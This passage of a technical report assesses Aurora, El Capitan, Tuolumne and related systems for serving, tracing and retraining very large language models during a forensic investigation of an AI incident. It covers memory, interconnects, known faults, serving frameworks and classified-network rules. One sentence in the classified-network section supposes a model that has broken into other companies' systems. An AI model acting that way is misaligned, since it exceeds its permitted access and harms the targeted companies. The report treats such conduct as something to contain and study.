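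In Allen and colleagues' tests, a typical Aurora accelerator reached 420 trillion operations a second in BF16. A whole Frontier accelerator reached about 250 trillion at best in Singh and colleagues' simple test, and Frontier has four per node to Aurora's six. Memory speeds are closer. A Max 1550 reads its HBM at a measured 2.1 TB/s, or 12.6 TB/s per node. A Frontier node has a peak of 12.8 TB/s, which real programs don't reach. On hardware alone, an Aurora node should read a long log much faster than a Frontier node and write new text at a similar speed.

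The matrix circuits accept TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format), BF16, FP16, INT8 and INT4, but not FP8 or FP4. A model in FP8 or FP4 needs the same conversion or unpacking as on Frontier. Kimi-K2.5's weights are in INT4, but the 4-bit circuits may not help much, because the INT4 support that Intel (2026) plans for PyTorch covers only the weights. It would save memory without speeding up the arithmetic. Kimi-K2.5 would fit on one node if the INT4 routines for its experts worked on this chip.

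The links between Aurora's accelerators are slow. Lockwood lists measured speeds of 185 GB/s between the two tiles of one accelerator but only 15.7 to 18.9 GB/s between tiles on different accelerators. Frontier's links between accelerators have peak speeds of 50 to 100 GB/s. Each Aurora tile has a direct link to one tile on each of the other five accelerators, so it can use several links at once. The low link speeds affect prefill most, because the tiles then exchange results for thousands of tokens at a time. The network between nodes is better, with eight 25 GB/s connections giving each node 200 GB/s, twice as much as on Frontier. When all twelve tiles in a node communicate, each gets about 17 GB/s.

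### Software for a discontinued chip

Intel no longer sells the Max 1550. CRN's *Intel To Sunset First-Gen Max Series GPU* reports that the Max Series reached the market in early 2023, after about two years of delays that also held up Aurora, and that Intel decided in 2024 to wind it down. Intel's *2523.31*, the notes for a driver release, says the line is in a "stable and mature phase". Intel has ended the regular driver releases that added features and now maintains one final long-term branch. Its *Release Notes* show that this branch was still receiving updates in 2026, including small fixes for the Max Series.

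Ordinary owners of Intel's Max 1550 get little help from the company. When Hua Howard asked on Intel's forum how to get one working, a support technician replied that Intel had discontinued the product and moved it to self-service support. Argonne has a much closer relationship with Intel. Its public list of Aurora faults gives Intel's ticket numbers for many of them, with expected fix dates as late as December 2026.

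A new model can run on an old chip if its developer wrote it in ordinary PyTorch operations and PyTorch still supports the chip. PyTorch's *Getting Started on Intel GPU* (2026) lists the Max Series as supported hardware. Intel retired its separate PyTorch add-on at the end of March 2026 and directed users to standard PyTorch, which now contains the code for Intel's GPUs. So an investigator could probably get an unfamiliar design to run on Aurora, though perhaps slowly.

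Running a new model fast is harder, because new designs often need special routines, as on Frontier. Intel's goals for future work include production-ready support for vLLM and SGLang, faster routines for FP8 and 4-bit formats, and support for its next GPUs. When Google released its Gemma 4 models in spring 2026, Intel (2026) advertised immediate support on its Arc graphics cards. Some of that code may also run on the Max 1550, which has a related design, but Intel has little commercial reason to tune the code for a chip it no longer sells. Argonne's staff and any Intel engineers they could enlist would have to write the missing routines.

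### Llama-3.1-405B on two nodes

ALCF's *Inference with vLLM on Aurora* gives instructions for running a very large model, using Llama-3.1-405B as its example. Oak Ridge's guide to Frontier has no such instructions. In BF16, the weights of Llama-3.1-405B take 810 GB, slightly too much for one Aurora node.

A user first loads ALCF's standard AI software, which includes vLLM 0.15.0. New vLLM releases add support for new model designs, so a model released after 0.15.0 may need a newer version, which someone would have to build for Intel's chips. The weights of common open models are already on Flare, a storage system that all the nodes share. The user then runs a script that starts Ray, a program for coordinating processes on several machines, and makes eight tiles available on each of two nodes. A single command starts vLLM with eight-way tensor parallelism inside each node and a two-stage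 pipeline between them. Each of the sixteen tiles holds about 51 GB of weights.

Four tiles on each node stay idle because of how tensor parallelism divides attention. Each layer's attention is made up of separate units called heads, and vLLM gives every tile the same number of them. Llama-3.1-405B has 128 heads, which divide evenly among eight tiles but not among twelve. ALCF therefore recommends groups of four or eight tiles. Using eight leaves a third of the node's memory and arithmetic capacity unused. The eight tiles have 512 GB of memory, the same as a Frontier node, so a trillion-parameter model in BF16 again needs about five nodes instead of three. A team could try to use all twelve tiles by running three pipeline stages per node, each on a group of four tiles, but this would require changes to ALCF's script.

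ALCF also tells users to choose a number of pipeline stages that divides the number of layers evenly. The 126 layers of Llama-3.1-405B split into two groups of 63. DeepSeek's V3 family has 61 layers, a prime number, so no pipeline would satisfy this rule. But vLLM can make uneven groups, so a DeepSeek model should still run, with some stages doing slightly more work than others.

ALCF's command also includes an option called "enforce eager", which switches off two optimisations. vLLM normally compiles the model into faster code, then records the sequence of GPU routines so that it can replay them with little overhead. Without these steps, the processor has to launch every routine individually. This slows decoding the most, because each routine there does little arithmetic. An investigator might choose the same setting anyway, because it is easier to insert code that records or alters activations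 when the routines run one by one.

ALCF's example limits each conversation to 8,192 tokens, far fewer than the 100,000-token log discussed earlier. ALCF explains that a limit can be necessary to fit a model into memory, but a much higher one should be possible here, even allowing for working space. The sixteen tiles have about 200 GB left after the weights are loaded, and a 100,000-token log needs 52 GB of key-value cache.

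#### Known faults

The first time a user runs a model on Aurora, vLLM may reject the model's configuration because of a fault in how vLLM fills a cache directory. ALCF supplies a script that downloads the missing information in advance, but it needs an internet connection through ALCF's proxy, and users must run it again whenever they move the cache. An investigator with a secret model would presumably want the nodes cut off from the internet, and would then have to prepare these files by hand.

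ALCF's *Early User Notes and Known Issues* lists several more faults that affect language models. In February 2026, tests of two important vLLM routines failed on Aurora, one that computes attention and one that multiplies tokens by the weights of their experts. A newer software module and compiler fixed the failures, but the entry was still open in September. vLLM's asynchronous scheduler, which prepares the next step while the GPUs work on the current one, has also failed since at least March. GPU memory leaks when tiles collect data from one another and the program then clears its memory cache, and this leak could eventually stop a long job.

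Some entries describe wrong answers, which are more dangerous for an investigation than crashes. Most of these entries concern compilers and simulation codes, but ALCF advises all users to check their results. Before drawing conclusions about an unfamiliar model, a team could run an open model on the same nodes and compare its token probabilities with those from an NVIDIA machine.

Large jobs also fail often. In September 2025, ALCF warned that system faults might interrupt them as often as once an hour. If a 2,048-node job fails hourly and every node is equally likely to cause the failure, a two-node job would run for about six weeks on average before a fault stopped it.

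### From a batch job to a service

Running thousands of repeats of an incident calls for many copies of the model at once. A supercomputer's batch scheduler assigns a user a set of nodes for a fixed time, but the user has to start the model on each one. *ExaServe*, a 2026 framework from Globus Labs, a research group at the University of Chicago and Argonne, automates this work on Aurora.

The user specifies the model and number of nodes in one file and submits it with one command. When the scheduler grants the nodes, ExaServe starts Ray across them, copies the weights to each node and starts a vLLM or SGLang engine for every copy of the model. A proxy on the first node receives all requests at a single address and distributes them among the copies. Programs written for OpenAI's service can use this address without changes. By default ExaServe doesn't require a password, so a team with a sensitive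 model would need to enable the optional proxy that adds access keys and logs usage.

#### Copying the weights

Flare can deliver at most about 650 GB/s, according to Allen and colleagues. At that speed, reading Llama-3.1-405B once takes just over a second, and reading it separately for 128 copies takes nearly three minutes. The actual delay is likely to be longer, because thousands of processes would be opening the same files while other users' jobs compete for the storage. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super Computer* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that loading a model this way could make a job hang before it started.

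ExaServe avoids the problem by having one process read the weights from Flare and broadcast them over the network to the other nodes, which save them in local storage. When a pipeline splits the model across nodes, each node receives only the layers it will run, so a node with half of Llama-3.1-405B stores 405 GB instead of 810 GB. Vooturi and colleagues also load a model once and broadcast it, and they report that this makes start-up times much shorter.

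Loading software can cause a similar jam. Allen and colleagues write that loading PyTorch on many nodes at once can overwhelm the servers that keep track of files. A caching tool called Copper cuts the loading time by up to 90%.

Aurora also has a faster storage system, DAOS, with a theoretical peak of 31 TB/s. Lockwood reports that, as of 2026, users can access only 377 of its 1,024 servers. ALCF treats DAOS as temporary storage and warns that crashes have destroyed data on it, so it should not hold the only copy of any evidence.

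#### Small copies and split copies

Globus Labs tested ExaServe on up to 256 nodes. They ran 3,072 copies of Llama-3-8B, one on every tile. The service answered 27,100 of the 28,200 requests sent each second, with no errors, which Globus Labs count as 96% scaling efficiency. They split each copy of Llama-3.1-405B across two nodes, following ALCF's instructions. Efficiency fell to 67% when they increased the number of copies from two to 128, so the 128 copies did the work of about 86 running at full speed.

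Each copy of the small model runs entirely on one tile and never waits for another tile. Adding a node adds twelve independent copies, which share only the proxy and the network that carries requests. Each copy of the large model needs sixteen tiles working together across two nodes, which communicate over a network shared with all the other copies.

Splitting the model does not fully explain the lower efficiency, because the two copies at the start of the test were already split and had that overhead too. Something else must get worse as the number of copies grows. One likely cause is competition for the network. Another is that each copy runs only as fast as its slowest tile. If one tile in a hundred is slow, about 1% of the small copies and about 15% of the large copies will contain a slow tile.

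The two percentages are also hard to compare because the small model returned each answer in one piece, while the large model streamed its answers, sending text back as it generated it. Streaming creates many more messages for the proxy to handle, so part of the lost efficiency may come from streaming rather than from the size of the model.

Even at 67%, this arrangement suits an investigation. Spreading 3,000 reruns of an incident over 128 copies gives each copy about 23, few enough to generate together if the cache has room. If failures rise in proportion to the number of nodes, a 256-node job would be interrupted about every eight hours on the same assumptions as before, and ExaServe would have to restart the affected copies. The service provides only text and token probabilities, so an investigator who wants activations would need to change the engines behind it.

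### A gateway that keeps models ready

ExaServe's service lasts only as long as its batch job. Argonne also has a permanent gateway, described in *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025). Users send requests to one address, and the gateway finds a running copy of the model or asks the scheduler for nodes to start one. The published results come from Sophia, a cluster of 24 NVIDIA servers at Argonne, so they show how such a service works but don't measure Aurora's speed.

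In its first ten months, starting in July 2024, the gateway handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users and generated more than 10 billion tokens. Users sent about 4.1 million of the requests individually. The other 4.6 million arrived in 49 batches, which FIRST ran as separate, non-interactive jobs.

The gateway's response time depends on whether the model is already in memory. If it isn't, the user must wait in the scheduler's queue and then for the weights to load. Loading takes much longer for Llama-3.1-405B, which needs several servers, than for a model with 8 billion parameters. Users can check whether a model is running, loading or still in the queue. FIRST releases the nodes and the loaded model after two hours without a request, so investigators who spend longer than that discussing results between tests could lose the model and have to queue again.

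At one request a second, the median response time for Llama-3.3-70B was 9.2 seconds through the FIRST gateway and 3.0 seconds directly from vLLM. Under heavy load, throughput was higher through the gateway, at 1,677 tokens a second compared with 1,054, because it handled the volume of requests better than the version of vLLM then in use. Four copies of the model produced only 2.88 times as much text as one. Tanikanti and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the system that routes requests, which suggests that ExaServe's proxy could also account for some of the loss with Llama-3.1-405B.

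FIRST would need changes before it could serve a confidential investigation. It forwards every request through Globus Compute, a service that runs on Amazon's cloud, and the answers return the same way. The weights stay at Argonne, but the prompts and replies, which could include the log of the incident, pass through that cloud. FIRST also runs only functions that its administrators have registered in advance. This protects the cluster from malicious code, but an investigator would need the administrators' help to run any new code that records activations. The gateway logs all user activity, which would help a team show later exactly what it had asked the model.

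### Training mixture-of-experts models

Vooturi and colleagues at Intel tested whether Aurora could train large mixture-of-experts models. Their largest, Mula-220B-A10B, has 220 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. They wrote their own training program, Optimus, and began with smaller models to check that it worked.

One of these, Mula-7B-A1B, uses the design of OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and was trained on 4 trillion tokens from the same dataset. It averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, compared with 68.5% for OLMoE, which was trained on 1.3 passes through the data instead of one. Both improved at similar rates during training. This is good evidence that Aurora's hardware and software compute the training steps correctly over long runs. Few of the other experiments on these machines include a comparable check.

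For the 220-billion-parameter model, the team used an eight-node pipeline with eight layers on each node. Within a node, they divided the 240 experts among the twelve tiles, 20 to a tile. They could use every tile because 240 is a multiple of twelve. Kimi-K2.5's 384 experts would also divide evenly, but the 256 in DeepSeek's V3 family would not.

The team then added more copies of the model, going from 384 tiles to 12,288 (1,024 nodes). Speed per tile fell by about 10% by roughly 1,500 tiles and hardly changed after that. To test whether uneven demand for different experts caused the drop, they repeated the runs with every expert receiving the same number of tokens. Efficiency was about the same, so uneven demand was not the main cause.

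At 16 bytes per parameter, training this model takes 3.5 TB of memory, and the eight nodes have 6.1 TB of HBM. With the same number of parameters per node, a trillion-parameter model would need about 36 nodes, a tiny part of Aurora. If those nodes ran at a fifth of the measured BF16 speed, retraining Kimi-K2.5 on a billion tokens would take about three hours. By comparison, the team trained its largest model on 100 billion tokens.

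An investigator would normally receive a model's weights without the running averages that the developer's training algorithm had built up. Vooturi and colleagues tested a similar situation by saving only the weights and restarting with fresh averages, which made no significant difference to training. But they restarted their model during its original training, whereas a finished model has usually gone through several further stages, so an investigator should still watch for a disturbance in the first training steps.

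Getting good speed took a lot of programming. The standard code for OLMoE handled the experts inefficiently, so the team wrote new GPU routines that sort the tokens by expert and process many small multiplications together. They also found that sending every token to all twelve tiles was faster than sending it only to the tiles that needed it, because Intel's communication library handles the simpler pattern much better. The new routines and a change to how the tiles divide the training algorithm's data together made the largest model train 1.51 times as fast. A team retraining an unfamiliar model could start with the slower standard code, which would probably be adequate for a billion tokens.

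Optimus starts each run with spare nodes and restarts the run automatically when a node fails. Sometimes a faulty node keeps running but produces invalid values, which can spread to the weights and ruin the saved copies. Optimus checks every tile for these values and replaces the node when it finds them. The check would not catch a node that produced plausible but wrong numbers, so an investigator should repeat any surprising result on different nodes.

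The experiment is less informative about tracing a decision through a long log. The team trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. A log of 100,000 tokens is nearly fifty times as long and needs far more memory for activations. Optimus can recompute some activations to save memory, but it does not split a single long text across tiles. An investigator who wanted gradients for the whole log would probably have to add that feature first.

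## El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly serves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* reported its dedication to that mission and put its cost at $600 million. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built both El Capitan and Frontier with AMD chips, but El Capitan's are a generation newer and can compute in FP8. The machine is on a classified network, so few outside experts could use it.

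### One memory for processor and accelerator

AMD's MI300A combines 24 CPU cores and six GPU chiplets in one package with 128 GB of HBM. Software normally treats the six chiplets as a single GPU. Each of El Capitan's roughly 11,000 nodes has four of these packages and therefore 512 GB of HBM, the same as a Frontier node. A Frontier node also has 512 GB of ordinary memory, which El Capitan's nodes lack.

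On most machines, the CPU reads a model's weights into its own memory and then copies them to the GPU. On the MI300A, the two share the same memory, so the copy is unnecessary, and the CPU can read activations where the GPU left them. Standard PyTorch code copies the data anyway, because it assumes two separate memories. *ElMerFold* (Dryden and Van Essen, 2025) describes a Livermore add-on called LBANNv2 that skips these copies. Without it, a program that read a chip's whole share of the weights before moving them to the GPU would briefly hold two copies, and would run out of memory if the share exceeded about 60 GB.

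The disadvantage is that everything on the node shares the same memory. According to Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues (2025) in *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Workshop*, users can access about 120 GB per chip, or 480 GB per node, because the operating system takes the rest. The temporary directory is also in HBM, so storing a spare copy of the weights there would leave less room for the model. A trillion parameters in BF16 would fill about four nodes, and an investigator would request at least five, as on Frontier. Recorded activations (87 GB for the 100,000-token log discussed earlier) could stay in ordinary memory on Frontier, but on El Capitan the investigator would have to move them to storage quickly.

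Until May 2025, a job that ran out of memory could disable its nodes, because the operating system could not detect how much memory the GPUs were using. Administrators had to restart thousands of nodes a day. The system now stops the user's program before it disables the nodes.

In practice, sharing memory is practical only within each package. A GPU can reach the memory of the other three chips in its node, but Pankajakshan and colleagues warn that small tests ran up to 30 times slower when they used that memory. The software therefore still has to split a large model among the four chips. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) reports a bandwidth of 128 GB/s in each direction between every pair of chips, compared with 50 to 100 GB/s between Frontier's accelerators. Using four GPUs instead of eight also reduces waiting. By Mirzaei and Mitra's formula,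 it cuts the number of transfer delays per token from 854 to 366 for a 61-layer model.

### Number formats and measured speed

The MI300A's matrix circuits accept FP64, FP32, TF32, FP16, BF16, FP8 and INT8, but not FP4 or INT4. An FP8 model can therefore run without the conversion to BF16 that would double its size on Frontier. Llama-3.1-405B would fit on one node in FP8, with about 75 GB left for the key-value cache and working space. A trillion-parameter model in FP8 would need three nodes. Kimi-K2.5's 4-bit weights would still need to be unpacked into a supported format.

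In FP8, the same eight bits represent half the value on this chip that they do on NVIDIA's chips. Software can double the scale factors to compensate, which reproduces the weights exactly. The activations may still round differently, because the chip's largest FP8 value is 240 instead of 448. A replay would be closer to the original than one on Frontier, but not identical.

| Per MI300A | AMD's peak | Livermore's figure |
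| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s, measured |
| FP32 operations a second | 122.6 trillion | 82.6 trillion, measured |
| FP16 operations a second | 980.6 trillion | about 396 trillion, from the system total |
| FP8 operations a second | 1,961 trillion | none published |

Dryden and Van Essen measured the bandwidth and FP32 speed, and each was about two-thirds of AMD's peak. The FP16 figure is the "system peak" that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists for El Capitan, divided by its 46,080 chips. The FP32 entry in the same list is equivalent to 83 trillion per chip, almost exactly the measured speed, so the FP16 entry may also be a speed that programs reach in practice.

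At the measured bandwidth, a node reads its HBM at about 14 TB/s, compared with 12.6 TB/s on Aurora, so a model should generate text at similar speeds on either. *Comparing CPU and GPU compute of PERMANOVA on MI300A* (2025) measured 0.2 TB/s when the CPU cores read this memory and 3.0 TB/s when the GPU did, so an investigator with many activations to analyse should use the GPU.

El Capitan also benefits from software that AMD wrote for the MI300X, a more popular chip that it sells for AI work. The MI300X has the same architecture as El Capitan's chips, but with more GPU chiplets in place of the processor cores. Programs compiled for one will generally run on the other, so El Capitan should be able to use many of the fast vLLM routines that Frontier cannot. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes training a language model, ZAYA1, on 12 trillion tokens using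 MI300Xs. This is good evidence that the architecture can handle long training runs, although the cluster used a different network from El Capitan's and the team wrote many of its own routines.

### Loading a terabyte of weights

El Capitan's main file system holds 401 petabytes and can deliver about 2.6 TB/s to the whole machine. The machine also has 696 storage modules, called Rabbits, closer to the nodes. Each Rabbit has 16 solid-state drives for data and connects directly to 16 nodes. Dryden and Van Essen give the speed of each connection as 4 GiB/s. At that speed, five nodes could load 2 TB of weights in about a minute and a half, similar to the time Frontier's nodes would take to read them from their own drives.

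The Rabbits hold data only during a job, so each job must first copy the weights to them from the main file system. For a single start, loading directly from the main file system would probably be just as quick. The Rabbits are more useful when an inference engine crashes and must reload, or when hundreds of copies start at once. In August 2025, the standard Rabbit space was 200 GB per node. A fifth of a 2 TB model takes 400 GB, so an investigator would have to request more.

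Flux, Livermore's batch scheduler, limits ordinary jobs on El Capitan to 24 hours and 4,096 nodes. The size limit would hardly matter, since 4,096 nodes could hold about 800 copies of a trillion-parameter model in BF16. Investigators would have to reload the model every day because of the time limit, unless they obtained a special reservation.

The three NNSA laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) divide the machine's time in six-month periods. Under the rules that Pankajakshan and colleagues describe, 60% goes to projects chosen from formal proposals and the rest to long-running projects, and each laboratory gets 24 full-machine days. An investigation using 256 nodes for a month would use about 0.7 of a full-machine day. Livermore could presumably take that from its own share without waiting for the next round of proposals.

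Starting the software can take longer than loading the weights. As on Aurora, loading libraries on many nodes at once can overwhelm the file system, and a launch can take hours. A Livermore tool called Spindle coordinates the loading and usually cuts a full-machine launch to under two minutes. Spindle does not follow some standard file-system rules, so a new program may crash or fail to find its files. Pankajakshan and colleagues recommend a small test with Spindle switched off as the first check.

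The nodes run TOSS 4, Livermore's operating system based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Even Red Hat's version 9 uses glibc 2.34, which is slightly too old for vLLM's prebuilt packages, so a team would need the same workarounds as on Frontier. AMD's software also arrives late. In August 2025, Livermore expected that its communication library and one of its compilers would not support AMD's ROCm 7 until early 2026.

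Splitting a model across nodes requires more setup. PyTorch exchanges data between GPUs through RCCL, an AMD library that by default used a very slow method on El Capitan's network. Users had to build an Amazon plug-in to get good speed, then load a Livermore module to prevent a conflict that could make the program hang.

### Protein structures on 10,800 nodes

The largest published AI computation on El Capitan predicted the shapes of proteins. OpenFold 2, an open counterpart to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Livermore and AMD staff built a system called ElMerFold to run OpenFold 2 on El Capitan and its smaller unclassified sibling, Tuolumne. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they generated more than 41 million structures as training data for OpenFold 3. They did this during El Capitan's early testing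 period, before it moved to classified work.

ElMerFold ran on 10,800 nodes and produced about 2,400 structures a second. Its parallel efficiency was 72.9%, so the nodes did as much work as about 7,900 would at perfect efficiency. The whole process was 17.2 times as fast as the original version. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL caps SC25 with HPC leadership, major science advances and artificial intelligence* reports that this cut an eight-day computation to about 11 hours.

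Several of the improvements would help with language models too. The team kept OpenFold loaded between proteins instead of restarting it each time, and stored intermediate files on the Rabbits. Dryden and Van Essen write that the system would not have scaled without the Rabbits. Early heavy use also revealed faults in the Rabbits, which led to fixes.

The team gained more speed by rewriting GPU routines. The original version of one attention routine, which OpenFold's developers had tuned for NVIDIA's A100, took 2.30 milliseconds. A version in Triton took 1.12 milliseconds, and one in DaCe, which gives programmers closer control over memory, took 0.17 milliseconds. A closed developer's code could also give correct answers when it arrived but run just as far below the MI300A's potential.

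The efficiency figure carries over only to small language models. OpenFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, so every chip could run its own copy without waiting for other chips, as the tiles did with Llama-3-8B in the ExaServe test. OpenFold also processes a whole sequence at once, which resembles prefill more than decoding, so the results don't indicate how fast El Capitan would generate text one token at a time.

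### Language models on the same chip

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory provides language models to its staff, but mostly on other hardware. It lists a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four NVIDIA H100s in the classified zone and on AMD MI250s in a separate restricted zone. Users who need a different model can run it themselves on batch nodes with vLLM, or with a tool called Mastodon if the model needs several nodes. Nobody appears to have published how fast a large language model answers requests on El Capitan or Tuolumne.

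The evidence on training is better. The three NNSA laboratories wanted a model that could learn from all their data without sharing that data with one another. In federated training, each laboratory trains a copy of the model and sends only the weights to a central server, which averages them. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026) reports that MI300As matched or slightly exceeded H100s when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in FP8 on up to 32 nodes. Training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes.

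Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, shows that the AMD results in this comparison came from El Dorado, a smaller machine of the same design at Sandia. Carlson also reports that, with Llama-3.1-70B on 16 nodes of each type, each MI300A processed 637.8 tokens a second, compared with 390.6 for each H100. But the H100 run used tensor parallelism, splitting every layer across eight GPUs, while the MI300A run did not. Each H100 node had only four GPUs, so every group of eight had to exchange data over the network. The difference in speed therefore reflects how the model was split across GPUs at least as much as the chips themselves.

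Each MI300A sustained about 270 trillion operations a second, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Dash and colleagues got 122 trillion from a whole Frontier accelerator, though in BF16 and on a much larger model. At Carlson's measured speed, two passes through the 2-billion-token dataset should take 64 chips about 27 hours, but the complete training run took 38. Carlson reports frequent timeouts on the MI300A, unreliable saving and conversion of weights, and difficulty keeping a working version of Torchtitan, the training program. These problems may account for some of the extra time, and an investigator would probably face them too.

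The laboratories have since moved the system to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models there on their own restricted data. Staff can therefore retrain a language model on El Capitan despite its isolation, but the largest model in the published results has 70 billion parameters. Fully retraining a trillion-parameter model would take 16 TB of memory, or about 34 nodes, plus more for activations.

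### Working on a classified network

The developer of a closed model would want strong protection for the weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. El Capitan's network is designed to protect nuclear weapons information, and its users need security clearances. The network's isolation would also help if the model itself were dangerous. A model that had broken into other companies' systems could not reach them during a replay, although investigators would have to build imitations of any websites and tools it had used. Closed models have already been run on such a network. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos.

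The same isolation makes software hard to change. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explains that one-way links carry files from its unclassified networks to its classified ones. If a model needs a newer version of vLLM or a missing library, someone has to download it outside, check it and send it across. Getting a new model to run often takes many such fixes. Error logs cannot go back over the link, so an AMD engineer without a clearance might have to work from a description of the fault.

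Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's rules for running models, published in a user guide, would add further checks. Users must consult their security officer about unfamiliar models and treat downloads like software installations. The guide recommends weight files in the safetensors format over PyTorch's older format, which can contain harmful code. The developer of a closed model would probably also have to supply its own program for running the model, and Livermore would need to review that code before using it.

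The guide also says that Energy Department policy bars DeepSeek's models, including their downloadable weights, from all of the department's equipment, so the ban would also apply to Frontier and Aurora. Using any of these machines to investigate an incident involving a DeepSeek model would require an exemption. The guide warns that models trained on a banned model's output may also be a problem, and it could be hard to rule out such training for many open-weight models.

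Many specialists in the inner workings of language models work at AI companies and universities and lack security clearances, which can take months to obtain. Livermore has some expertise of its own, including a team led by Harshitha Menon that studies how language models reason about code for parallel computers. Cleared experts elsewhere might be able to connect remotely. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes Wormhole, a Livermore system for giving users secure access to programs across network boundaries, including from other nuclear security sites.

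Investigators would also need approval to take their findings off the classified network. A reviewer can read a written report but cannot realistically inspect 87 GB of activations number by number, so outside researchers might receive the conclusions without the data needed to check them. Similarly, Kotevska and colleagues published results from the federated training project's unclassified runs, but nobody outside the NNSA's facilities can reproduce the classified part. Even moving weights among the three laboratories required a formal agreement, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025).

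### What Tuolumne could do instead

Tuolumne has the same kind of nodes as El Capitan but only 1,152 of them. Authorised users can log in over the internet with two-factor authentication. Ordinary jobs can use up to 256 nodes, enough for 51 copies of a trillion-parameter model in BF16. If Livermore approved an open-weight model, outside experts could fully investigate it there and publish their data with far fewer restrictions.

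The developer of a closed model might object to Tuolumne's more open network. RZAdams, a 128-node machine of the same design, is in Livermore's restricted zone, which is unclassified but harder to access. Its nodes have about 61 TB of usable memory in total, several times what full retraining of a trillion-parameter model requires.

If the weights had to stay on El Capitan, a team could still do much of the preparation on Tuolumne. The team could get an open model of similar design running, write the tools for recording activations, and compare the model's token probabilities with those from Matrix, an unclassified Livermore cluster with 112 H100s. It could then send the finished software to El Capitan, where the matching hardware should make the software behave the same way. Uncleared experts could help with everything except the experiments on the secret weights. If the closed model had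 an unusual component the tools could not handle, these experts could write and test a fix on Tuolumne, but only if the developer let them know how the component worked.

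## Splitting one model across several nodes

A trillion-parameter model in BF16 needs about five nodes on Frontier or El Capitan and three to five on Aurora. The nodes must exchange data over the network for every token the model generates, and the time this takes depends on how the software splits the model. Llama-3.1-405B is a good example because several groups have run it across nodes, including Globus Labs on Aurora. It has 126 layers, and the vector passed between them has 16,384 numbers (32 KB in BF16).

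### One token's path

Suppose the model runs on four nodes with four GPUs each, and tensor parallelism splits every layer across all 16 GPUs. Each GPU starts a layer with the same 32 KB vector for the newest token. It runs its share of the attention heads and multiplies the result by its slice of the weights, which gives another full-length vector. The correct result is the sum of all 16 of these vectors, so the GPUs perform an all-reduce, which adds the vectors and gives every GPU the total. They perform another all-reduce after the feed-forward part of the layer, which contains the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. At each all-reduce, no GPU can continue until it has the total. The GPUs perform 252 all-reduces to produce one token.

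With pipeline parallelism between the nodes, each node holds 31 or 32 layers. The four GPUs inside a node still split each layer and perform all-reduces, but over fast local links. For each token, the vector crosses the network only three times, and then the last node sends the chosen token back to the first. A single conversation uses only one node at a time, leaving the other three idle.

### Delay and bandwidth

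Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan all use Slingshot, a network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). One of its 25 GB/s connections carries 32 KB in 1.3 microseconds. Starting a transfer between GPUs in different nodes can take longer than that, and an all-reduce needs many transfers in sequence.

In a ring all-reduce, the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring until the totals are complete, then pass the totals around again. Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, model the time this takes as

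2(NG − 1) × α + 2 × (NG − 1)/NG × M/β

where N is the number of nodes, G the GPUs per node, α the delay per transfer, M the message size and β the bandwidth between nodes. (Mirzaei and Mitra's formula counts one trip around the ring instead of two, so it gives half as many delays.) With 16 GPUs there are 30 delays. If each lasts 5 microseconds, they add up to 150 microseconds, while moving the data takes about 2.5. Doubling the bandwidth would save just over one microsecond. The 252 all-reduces would take 38 milliseconds per token, almost all of it delay.

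Some of the delay comes from synchronization rather than distance. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) timed all-reduces among eight NVIDIA H200s in a single server. With the usual method for this size, an 8 KB all-reduce took 5.11 microseconds. The GPUs spent 3.15 microseconds of that at barriers, waiting for confirmation that the others were ready or had finished. To measure how much all-reduces slow Llama-3.1-8B, they removed them, which ruins the output, and the model ran 43% faster. Their own method avoids most of the waiting and made the same model 18.6% faster with correct output. It relies on NVIDIA switches that can add numbers in transit, so it would not help on the three Energy Department machines.

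All-reduce messages grow with the number of conversations processed at once. With 32 conversations, Llama-3.1-405B sends 1 MB per all-reduce, and bandwidth starts to matter. During prefill, bandwidth matters more than latency.

### Where the time goes

Singhania and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Lawrence Livermore, measured these overheads on two machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Perlmutter, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California, has four A100s per node and the same Slingshot network as the three machines above. Vista, in Texas, has one GH200 per node and uses InfiniBand, as many AI clusters do.

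The team ran Llama-3.1-70B on 4 to 32 of Perlmutter's GPUs and Llama-3.1-405B on 16 to 128, both in BF16. It used vLLM, SGLang and YALIS, a simpler engine it had written to see how the time was spent. One workload had prompts of 2,363 tokens and answers of 128, so it was mostly prefill. The other had prompts of 1,426 tokens and answers of 3,072, so it was mostly decoding. The team gave each engine 8 or 32 prompts at once and timed how long it took to finish them all.

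Adding nodes helped much less than it should have. With tensor parallelism, the 70B model stopped getting faster at about 16 GPUs and sometimes slowed down after that. With pipeline parallelism between nodes, decoding slowed as the number of GPUs grew. Pipeline parallelism was better for the prefill workload with 32 prompts, and tensor parallelism was better for decoding.

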